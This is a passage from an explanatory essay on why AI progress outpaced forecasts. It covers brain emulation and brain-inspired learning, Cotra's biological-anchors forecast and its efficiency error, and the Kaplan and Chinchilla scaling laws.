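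Nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain by 2026. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping one could take 17 years and that checking the traced neurons alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks new techniques have cut the job to about five years and $100 million. Scientists can now swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which makes the connections visible under a light microscope, and make each neuron glow in its own colour. A Google AI system called PATHFINDER checks the tracing.

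A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly or how quickly neurons respond, so scientists also need recordings from living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has yet simultaneously recorded every spike from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Even in *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half of them for a few minutes in worms that are held still.

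Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of normal speed. But they had to guess most of the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron five to ten times too few synapses. That same year a group at Berkeley ran a model of the whole fruit fly brain using its real wiring. When they stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar, the resulting activity was reasonably close to recordings from real flies. The model could reproduce feeding and grooming, but it couldn't fly or learn. As Schons explains, the hard part is collecting enough data to set the neurons' parameters.

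Schons' optimistic guess is that the first emulation of a human brain will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, also says "likely a few decades", but one of its scientists helped write the 2025 report, so this is hardly an independent estimate.

Even the best-funded attempt to simulate a brain was still at an early stage in 2014. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and in 2009 he said that simulating a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which had related goals, began in 2013 with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter warning that the project was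 too narrow and might fail to meet its goals.

In 2015 Markram's team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex smaller than a grain of rice. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, though it produced a detailed brain atlas and a shared computing platform for neuroscience. According to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, several of the original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

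Brain emulation was far from ready when language models took off. It was also a much smaller effort than AI, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly. Its slow progress shows that AI could succeed first, but not what emulation could have achieved with the money and staff that went into AI. AI is now speeding up brain mapping, whereas people who planned to imitate the brain expected brain mapping to help them build AI.

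### Hanson's bet on emulations

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which emulations of human brains do nearly all the work. It assumes that these emulations will arrive before other kinds of human-level AI.

In an interview in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared brain emulation to running an old program on a new computer. One could study the program, guess how it works and write a new version, or make the new computer behave like the old one and run the program unchanged, without understanding it. Doing the latter for a brain would require cheap computers, good enough scans and a model of each type of brain cell. Hanson expected all three within about a century.

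Hanson thought ordinary AI would take longer. Judging by past progress, he estimated that a typical subfield of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he saw intelligence as a large collection of fairly specific tools, which researchers would have to invent one at a time. He had also seen impressive AI demonstrations come and go, so new ones didn't persuade him that this time was different. In the book he gave its analysis at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future, and he later raised this to 80%.

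Hanson was right that capable AI would not require understanding the brain, but wrong to expect a separate program for each task. One training method gave a single network the ability to translate and to write essays and proofs, so progress in the old subfields was a poor guide to later progress.

His dates have moved, but not far. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his later posts, quotes him as expecting a great economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". The outline of a podcast with him, on The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* page, includes a comparison of emulations with language models and a chapter on reaching full human-level AI "in the next 60-90 years". If that is his own estimate, he has brought his forecast for ordinary AI forward by a century or more. His prediction is still open, because AI can't yet do every job. But the most advanced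 simulated worm can crawl but can't learn, while language models have solved two Millennium problems, so emulation research would have to speed up enormously for emulations to arrive first.

### Hinton's change of mind

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spent his career hoping that networks would improve as they became more like the brain. He told The Spectator in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* that he had believed brains were better for 49 of his 50 years in the field. In 2023 he announced that he had changed his mind.

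Geoffrey Hinton was struck by how much language models did with so few connections. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots have about 1 trillion. Yet he said that GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, according to WCCB Charlotte's *4 Dangers That Most Worry AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. If a network with a hundredth of the connections could hold hundreds of times the knowledge, perhaps it had a better way of learning than the brain does.

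These numbers are very rough because OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4 and nobody has a good unit for knowledge. Hinton wrote in his summary of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more" than a person, rather than hundreds. A synapse is also more complicated than a parameter, since its strength varies from moment to moment and depends on chemistry that no language model has. The comparison shows that a network can be very knowledgeable with fewer connections than a brain, but not which of them learns better.

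Hinton's argument about learning rules is stronger. Backpropagation needs an exact record of what the network calculated in order to correct each connection, and a digital computer has that record. A brain has no obvious way to send such detailed corrections back through its synapses, which carry signals in one direction, and its cells are all slightly different. Hinton writes that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for such hardware.

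Hinton had tried to find an alternative to backpropagation himself. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he proposed a method that a brain could more plausibly use, in which each layer of a network learns from its own activity without corrections from later layers. It was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did slightly worse on several small test problems. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov and colleagues had tested other rules based on guesses about how the brain learns. On a large collection of photographs, these rules did far worse than backpropagation.

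Hinton's other point is that digital models can share what they learn. Suppose $K$ copies of a model start with the same parameters $w$ and each reads different text. Copy $k$ calculates $g_k$, the direction in which changing each parameter would increase its error. The training program averages these results and gives every copy the same update:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

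Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. After the update, every copy has learned from all the text, including the parts it didn't read. People can't do this, because no synapse in one brain corresponds exactly to a synapse in another. They have to explain things to each other in words, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". In remarks published by MIT Sloan, he added that a model can outlast its hardware, since another machine can run the same parameters.

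Training a network on many machines at once allows a model to read more than any person could in a lifetime. Engineers were already doing this before 2014, so it doesn't explain why people were surprised. Hinton knew the technique well, but he gave it more importance in 2023, after he had seen what the models could do.

### Models need far more text than people do

An obvious objection to Hinton is that people learn from far fewer words. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many.

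The model was trained on about 37 tokens for each of its 405 billion parameters, while a 13-year-old has heard about one word for every million connections in the brain. A language model has fewer connections than a brain and far more experience, so the same learning rule is unlikely to be best for both.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Children also see, touch, move and ask questions, and evolution has given them a brain that is ready to learn a language. The models also learn to do things that no child could do after hearing those 100 million words, such as writing software or answering medical questions in dozens of languages. A fairer comparison would train a model on as many words as a child gets and test it only on the kinds of things children learn.

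In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The text includes transcribed conversation, children's books and subtitles. The tests mostly cover grammar and simple comprehension. For instance, a model should give a higher probability to "The dogs near the house bark" than to the same sentence ending in "barks".

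*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning models, which were modified transformers trained to fill in missing words, beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on easy sentences before harder ones, but this mostly did not help.

The next year's contest had a division for models that learned from pictures as well as text, which is a little closer to a child's experience. No entry in that division beat the organisers' own baseline models, according to Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*. The best text-only entry combined two ordinary training objectives, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. Hu and colleagues also found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher, despite the same limit on text. For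 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the data, partly to stop the contest from rewarding access to more computing power.

These results suggest that a transformer can learn a good deal of grammar from about as much text as a person encounters in language. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning or general knowledge, and nobody has built a model that could pass a university exam after training on only 100 million words. People still learn better from limited data, and BabyLM has not shown how to replicate that advantage. This hardly held developers back for most of the period since 2014, because they could compensate with more text.

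### What language models took from the brain

Artificial neural networks loosely imitate the brain. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simple mathematical neuron in 1943, and by the end of the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built a machine that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. Language models still use both ideas. They needed only a few simple ideas from neuroscience, all of which had been available for decades.

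The later inventions mostly came from engineering. Attention is named after a psychological process, but Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it because squeezing each sentence into a fixed-length summary made their translations worse. The transformer then dropped the running summary of the words read so far. That was arguably the more brainlike part, since people also take in a sentence one word at a time and can't look back at all of it at once.

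Before 2020, most image networks copied part of the arrangement of the visual cortex, where each cell responds to a small patch of what the eye sees. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) tested a transformer with very little of this structure built in. The transformer did worse than the older networks when trained on about a million images and better when trained on hundreds of millions, so copying the visual cortex was an advantage only when data was scarce.

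Some researchers think that models have become like the brain without anyone intending it. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. They fitted a formula to predict the brain's activity during a sentence from a model's internal values for the same sentence, then tested it on sentences they had held back. For some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all the activity that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at guessing the next word also matched the brain better, which might mean that both the models and the brain rely on prediction.

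Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) examined the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and were unconvinced. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike, whatever the person is reading. If researchers hold back scans at random, a formula can predict them well just because it was fitted to the neighbouring scans. Feghhi and colleagues found that a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did on this kind of test. Even untrained models had scored surprisingly well in earlier work, and in one set of recordings, sentence length and word position accounted for those scores.

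With better tests, trained models still predicted some brain activity that these simple features did not, so the resemblance is partly real, though much weaker than the first results suggested. Even a strong resemblance would have come from training on text, not from copying the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation of the person's brain would have the memory or report that it had none.

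Few recent ideas from neuroscience have clearly improved the largest models, which suggests that imitating the brain was not the way forward. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) argues that the brain has been a valuable source of ideas. One of its examples is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned to play Atari games by repeatedly going over stored experiences, much as the brain seems to replay memories during rest. The method succeeded, but pretraining a language model doesn't depend on it.

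Many recent models use only part of the network for each token, and brains also keep most of their neurons quiet at any moment. But developers adopted this to save computation, and the similarity seems incidental. A Chinese team built SpikingBrain (2025), a large language model with artificial neurons that fire in pulses, but it started from the parameters of an existing transformer. Its main advantage was speed on very long texts. The public evidence indicates that the large improvements did not come from imitating the brain, but AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so an important borrowing could have gone unnoticed.

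### Whether brain-like learning is still needed

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will not reach fully general intelligence and that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will. He thinks researchers have yet to discover the most important thing AI could borrow from the brain, a fairly simple learning method that the cortex runs. His best evidence is that humans invented language, mathematics and industry with no existing text to learn from, whereas language models learned from what people had already written.

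The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models how to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel argued that this preparation would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do, because people learn on the job and don't need to rehearse every piece of software in advance.

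Both identify a real weakness, and the mathematical results of 2026 address only part of it. Models have now solved problems whose answers were in no existing text, so it is hard to argue that they can only repeat what people know. But computers can easily check a proof, and the Riemann proof took months of expert guidance, so it doesn't show that a model could steadily improve over a year in an unfamiliar job. Patel has since become more optimistic about the speed of progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of what happened in mathematics.

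Byrnes could still be right about the final stage. His view makes the success of language models more surprising, because it implies that they got this far without the ingredient he considers essential. But neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's learning method for decades, so if language models do stall, there is no particular reason to expect someone to find it soon afterwards.

### How much of the surprise this explains

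There is very strong evidence that building capable AI did not require understanding how the brain produces thought, because language models work and there is still no accepted theory of how the brain does it. The evidence is almost as strong that it did not require copying the brain's wiring, since nobody has mapped even a mouse's brain. It is less certain that AI had no need for the brain's learning rule. Backpropagation has beaten every brain-like rule that researchers have tried at scale, but they have never had the brain's actual rule to test, and people still learn from far less text than models do.

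That removes one good reason to expect slow progress, but the 2012–2013 survey gave little sign that forecasters were relying on it. Hanson is the clearest example of someone who both believed in copying the brain and forecast very slow progress for ordinary AI, and he was unusual.

The dates of the forecasting errors are a bigger problem for this explanation. By 2022 it was clear that GPT-3 had come from a method that ignored most of neuroscience, yet the largest error, on the Millennium problems, came from a survey in December 2024. The respondents were AI researchers who knew that the field was advancing without a map of the brain.

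Not needing neuroscience also can't explain why language models advanced so quickly, because neuroscience was just as unnecessary in 2014, when networks were mistranslating a doctor's status as a patient's state of health. Something else must have made the same basic method so much better over the following twelve years.

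## What brain-based estimates of computing needs got wrong

Forecasters could use the brain to estimate how much computation AI would need, even though developers didn't have to copy it. A machine as capable as a brain might need a similar amount of computation, and forecasters could then estimate when somebody would be able to pay for that much. They call such an estimate a biological anchor.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the most detailed forecast of this kind. Her employer, the foundation Open Philanthropy, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) was about 2050. Most people who make such forecasts now expect transformative AI sooner.

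Cotra's forecast is a good test case because it could have been wrong in two ways. She may have set the target too high, in which case AI needs less computing than comparisons with the brain suggest. Or developers may have approached the target faster than she assumed, in which case the error had nothing to do with the brain comparison.

### How the forecast worked

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began with the training compute that such a model would need using the methods of 2020. Her main formula was

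$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model does for each second of experience. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she multiplied it by ten to allow for the shortcomings of existing networks. $P$ is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples. Cotra chose $K$ and $\alpha$ mainly based on how much more data existing models needed as they grew.

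$H$ is the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting text this might be a second, because the next word immediately shows how good the guess was. For running a research project it might be years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The other terms multiply to about 10³⁰ FLOP, so a horizon of 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours, gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

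Cotra thought models with short horizons could do plenty of useful work. To automate customer service calls, she suggested training a model on internet text, then on transcripts of calls, and finally by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT in much the same way two years later. But Cotra thought a transformative model might need a horizon of years, because natural selection had shaped some human abilities over whole generations.

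The formula produced three anchors, for short, medium and long horizons, and Cotra added three more. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
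| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | The computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The highest anchor is ten trillion times the lowest, and both required bold assumptions. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do only about 10²⁴ in 32 years. Cotra raised this figure a great deal, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because the low figure implied that developers could already have built transformative AI. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that their average computing power was that of a nematode worm.

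Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the three horizon anchors, including 30% to the medium one. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were much too low.

She then estimated what developers could afford. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

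Combining these estimates, Cotra calculated about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. AI Impacts' survey of researchers two years later had a median of 2060 for a somewhat different milestone, so comparing AI with the brain had not made Cotra unusually pessimistic. In August 2022 she changed her own median to 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

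### Developers moved faster than she assumed

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson extended the model to include the help AI would give to AI research, which made the median about ten years earlier, at 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared both forecasts with data Epoch AI had since collected. Alexander describes the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026).

The comparison uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If developers have twice as much compute as last year, and a better method needs only a third as much compute for the same result, their effective compute has grown sixfold. The table shows growth per year. Alexander gives the efficiency figures and the totals, and dividing the totals by the efficiency figures gives the assumed growth in training compute.

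| | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which includes the gains from better methods, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Training compute alone happened to grow at that same rate.

Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, though they left out the fact that companies would also run each training job for longer. Their big mistake was efficiency. To see how much it matters, suppose that in 2020 developers needed 10¹² times as much effective compute as they had. This is about the distance from GPT-3, which took roughly 10²³ FLOP, to the medium-horizon anchor. At a growth rate of $g$ per year, the time needed is

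$$t = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

Growth of this size takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. The error about efficiency was by far the larger one, since correcting it alone would cut the 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth in training compute would cut them to 18.

Cotra's original forecast assumed slower growth than 3.6 times a year in the long run. She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then slow down, and the rates she assumed after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the same total increase takes 30 years, from 2020 to 2050.

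Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but faster growth explains only part of the change. In the version of the model Crox used, faster growth alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute needed from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That estimate was largely a guess, so the 2030 date is weak evidence that underestimating growth was the model's only error.

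### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's efficiency figure came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, studied programs that name the object in a photograph. They trained networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in neural networks. The most efficient network from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

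Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers had been working directly on image classification, while nobody could yet work directly on a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She admitted that she had done "very little research" on efficiency and expected many readers to choose a different number.

Most of the error came from relying on image classifiers, though her adjustment also went in the wrong direction. If she had kept the rate of 1.7, the example would have given 18 years instead of 22. With the actual rate of 3.0, it would have given 13.

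Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's level of accuracy was an easy target by 2019, and that efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks, where researchers haven't yet made the obvious improvements. This may be right in general, but Hernandez and Brown didn't find this pattern among image classifiers. When they repeated the calculation for a higher level of accuracy, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as before.

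Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in translation than in image classification. The 2017 transformer needed 61 times less computation to match Google's 2014 translation network, so the computation required halved every six months, or fell about fourfold each year. These two systems are much closer to a modern language model than any image classifier is, so Cotra's main source already contained a better number for her purpose. Hernandez and Brown also warned that their image figure was probably an underestimate for the most advanced AI.

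The translation result was a good reason to consider a wider range of rates for efficiency growth, though it would have been reckless to assume fourfold growth every year for decades because of one invention. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised Cotra for using single fixed values for efficiency and hardware prices, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. He also guessed correctly that efficiency would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

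The actual figure of 3.0 is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several estimates close to it, but researchers disagree about what those estimates measure.

### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, rejected the anchors altogether in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He thought the brain's computation was no guide to what a very different machine would need. He also expected new ideas to change the requirements in ways no smooth trend could capture. For example, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, however much they spent, but by 1920 building one was routine.

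In an argument that Alexander quotes in his 2022 review, Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's approach seemed to imply AI methods had become about 50 times more efficient since the days before deep learning. He found this absurd, because it would mean the old methods could have done anything deep learning could do in 2021, given 50 times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky was right that the measured trend left out an important kind of progress, and Hernandez and Brown had noticed much the same problem. They could measure efficiency only after some network had reached a given level, so they missed the advances that first made that level possible. For example, they guessed that DeepMind's early Atari-playing network might have needed at least 1,000 times more computation to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the company's later Go program.

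According to Alexander, the revolution Yudkowsky expected had not happened by February 2026, and models had mostly improved in line with existing trends. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. He could therefore be right about an earlier date if deep learning succeeded quickly or if researchers found something better. Alexander thinks the first happened.

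Some readers thought Alexander had dismissed the idea of a revolution too easily. Around 2024, developers found that writing out long reasoning before answering made models much more capable without a comparable increase in training compute. Alexander considered this improvement too small to explain the forecasting error, but he wrote before most of the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, which make it harder to call the improvement small.

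The blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, that an elaborate model could depend almost entirely on one or two poorly supported numbers. He was mainly worried about the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, which has caused little error so far. He also mentioned that the efficiency forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that reliance turned out to be the crucial weakness. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra had spent most of her time on the computing target and relatively little on the trends in hardware and efficiency.

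Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms but still found the forecast useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that it could show which dates were reasonable even if it could not identify the right one. He put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and he had little sympathy for the view that it was more likely than not by 2036. That limit depended on the forecast's slow growth rates, and it is hard to defend now that developers are achieving the same growth in about half the time.

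### Whether the target was too high

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors made little difference, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out and using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days, gives almost the same date. Others have replied that estimating the target was the hard part and that nobody has solved it. Averaging works well when several estimates are imprecise measurements of the same thing, but it is much less useful if none of them is reliably connected to what an AI needs.

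These critics have a point, because the anchors lead to quite different dates even at the actual growth rate. The table shows how long it would take to reach each anchor from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 if the growth rate stayed constant.

| Anchor | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 16 | 9 |
| Genome | 18 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
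| Long horizon | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

Growth this fast can't continue forever, so the later dates are less reliable. But according to the table, developers would have reached the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, in about 2025, so we can roughly check it. The models of that year were impressive, but they did not transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution had. If the efficiency figures are about right, the lifetime anchor was probably too low. However, companies can take years to make use of a new technology, so a sufficiently capable model might exist for a while before it visibly changed the economy.

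Cotra's forecast therefore gives little support to the idea that AI was easier than the brain suggested. She is known to have underestimated how fast developers would approach her anchors, and the only anchor they have clearly had time to reach seems, if anything, to have been too low an estimate of the computation needed. Nobody can check the others until a transformative model exists. If one arrived in 2030, at the actual growth rate, it would have taken the equivalent of about 2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 15 times less than the medium-horizon anchor, which is a small error given that the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

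## More computation: steady returns and rising spending

People underestimated how long more computation would keep improving language models, and greatly underestimated how much of it companies would buy. In the early years of neural networks, few researchers expected larger training runs to keep improving results. Cotra came close to predicting how much developers would spend on computation, but many other forecasters did not.

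### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, described experiments with transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text and recorded the loss that each one reached. On a chart with both axes marked in powers of ten, loss fell along an almost straight line as training compute grew. The formula for that line is

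$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$L$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute. $C_c$ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which depends on details such as how the program splits text into tokens. The exponent, 0.050, determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The formula assumes that the developer has plenty of text and picks the best model size for the available compute. Researchers call this kind of fitted formula a scaling law.

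Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. If the loss starts at 2.00, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.78 and raises that probability to 17%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

The shape of a network had surprisingly little effect on its performance. Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A developer with money could therefore make progress without first finding a better design.

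OpenAI soon trained GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments. For GPT-3's training compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.76. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern (2020) put the model's actual loss at about 1.73, based on OpenAI's published results. The two figures come from different collections of text, so such a close match is partly luck, but the trend had clearly continued.

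One piece of advice from the 2020 work did not last. Kaplan and colleagues told developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and only a little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, a correction that made the same compute go further. They thought the earlier team had gone wrong by using mostly very small models and by not adjusting the training schedule to the amount of text. Their own formula separates the two ingredients:

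$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since no predictor can always guess the next word. $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how much the model's limited size adds to the loss, and $B$ and $\beta$ describe how much the limited amount of training text adds. Training takes roughly $6ND$ FLOP.

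The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a chart and found that the published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are $E$ = 1.82, $A$ = 482, $\alpha$ = 0.348, $B$ = 2,085 and $\beta$ = 0.366.

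To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives the following values for Chinchilla and for larger budgets, if model size and the amount of text grow in equal proportion.

| Compute compared with Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.157 |
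| 10 times | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.92 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.86 | 0.046 |

Returns are steady in the sense that each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss. The absolute reduction shrinks each time, however, and ten times the compute would lower Chinchilla's total loss by less than 3%. The 2020 formula gives an 11% reduction at any scale because it has no minimum loss, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend would have to flatten eventually. The people who predicted diminishing returns were therefore right about the loss, but they missed how valuable a small reduction in it could be.

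The main results have held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three ways to count the parameters of Hoffmann's models, with counts that differed by up to 15%. All three led to the same recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now often exceed this ratio by a wide margin on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

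Nobody has shown that the same line must continue at every scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions because different experiments give different slopes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls them highly predictive over a limited range but mentions cases where simple versions fail.

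### The scaling hypothesis and the Bitter Lesson

The scaling hypothesis is that simple learning methods become broadly capable when they have enough compute and varied data. This is a much bolder claim than a scaling law, which only describes how loss falls. In the strong version that Gwern set out after GPT-3, researchers who have a network design that scales can just train it at ever larger sizes, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so many different examples.

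Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn a similar conclusion from the history of AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning overtook those programs as computers got faster. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers like to believe that their own insights make a program work.

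The essay was good advice about which methods to pursue, but it gave no rate of progress, so nobody could have used it to forecast a MATH score. Language models also fit its argument imperfectly, because they learn from text containing an enormous amount of human knowledge, even though very little is built into their design.

Most researchers had expected less from scale. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall that around 2010 the common view was that larger models would bring diminishing returns. Bengio still had similar doubts in 2014. Gwern recalls respected experts between 2014 and 2016 warning of fundamental flaws in neural networks and of another "AI winter", a period of scarce funding. Gwern is a partisan and names few of these experts, but this recollection matches Sevilla's.

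The doubts were reasonable. Gwern lists several ways in which the hypothesis could have failed:

- Learning to reason from text might have taken more text than exists.
- The models might have gone on absorbing facts and surface patterns without learning anything deeper.
- The transformer might have stopped improving at some mediocre level, so that researchers needed a different design.

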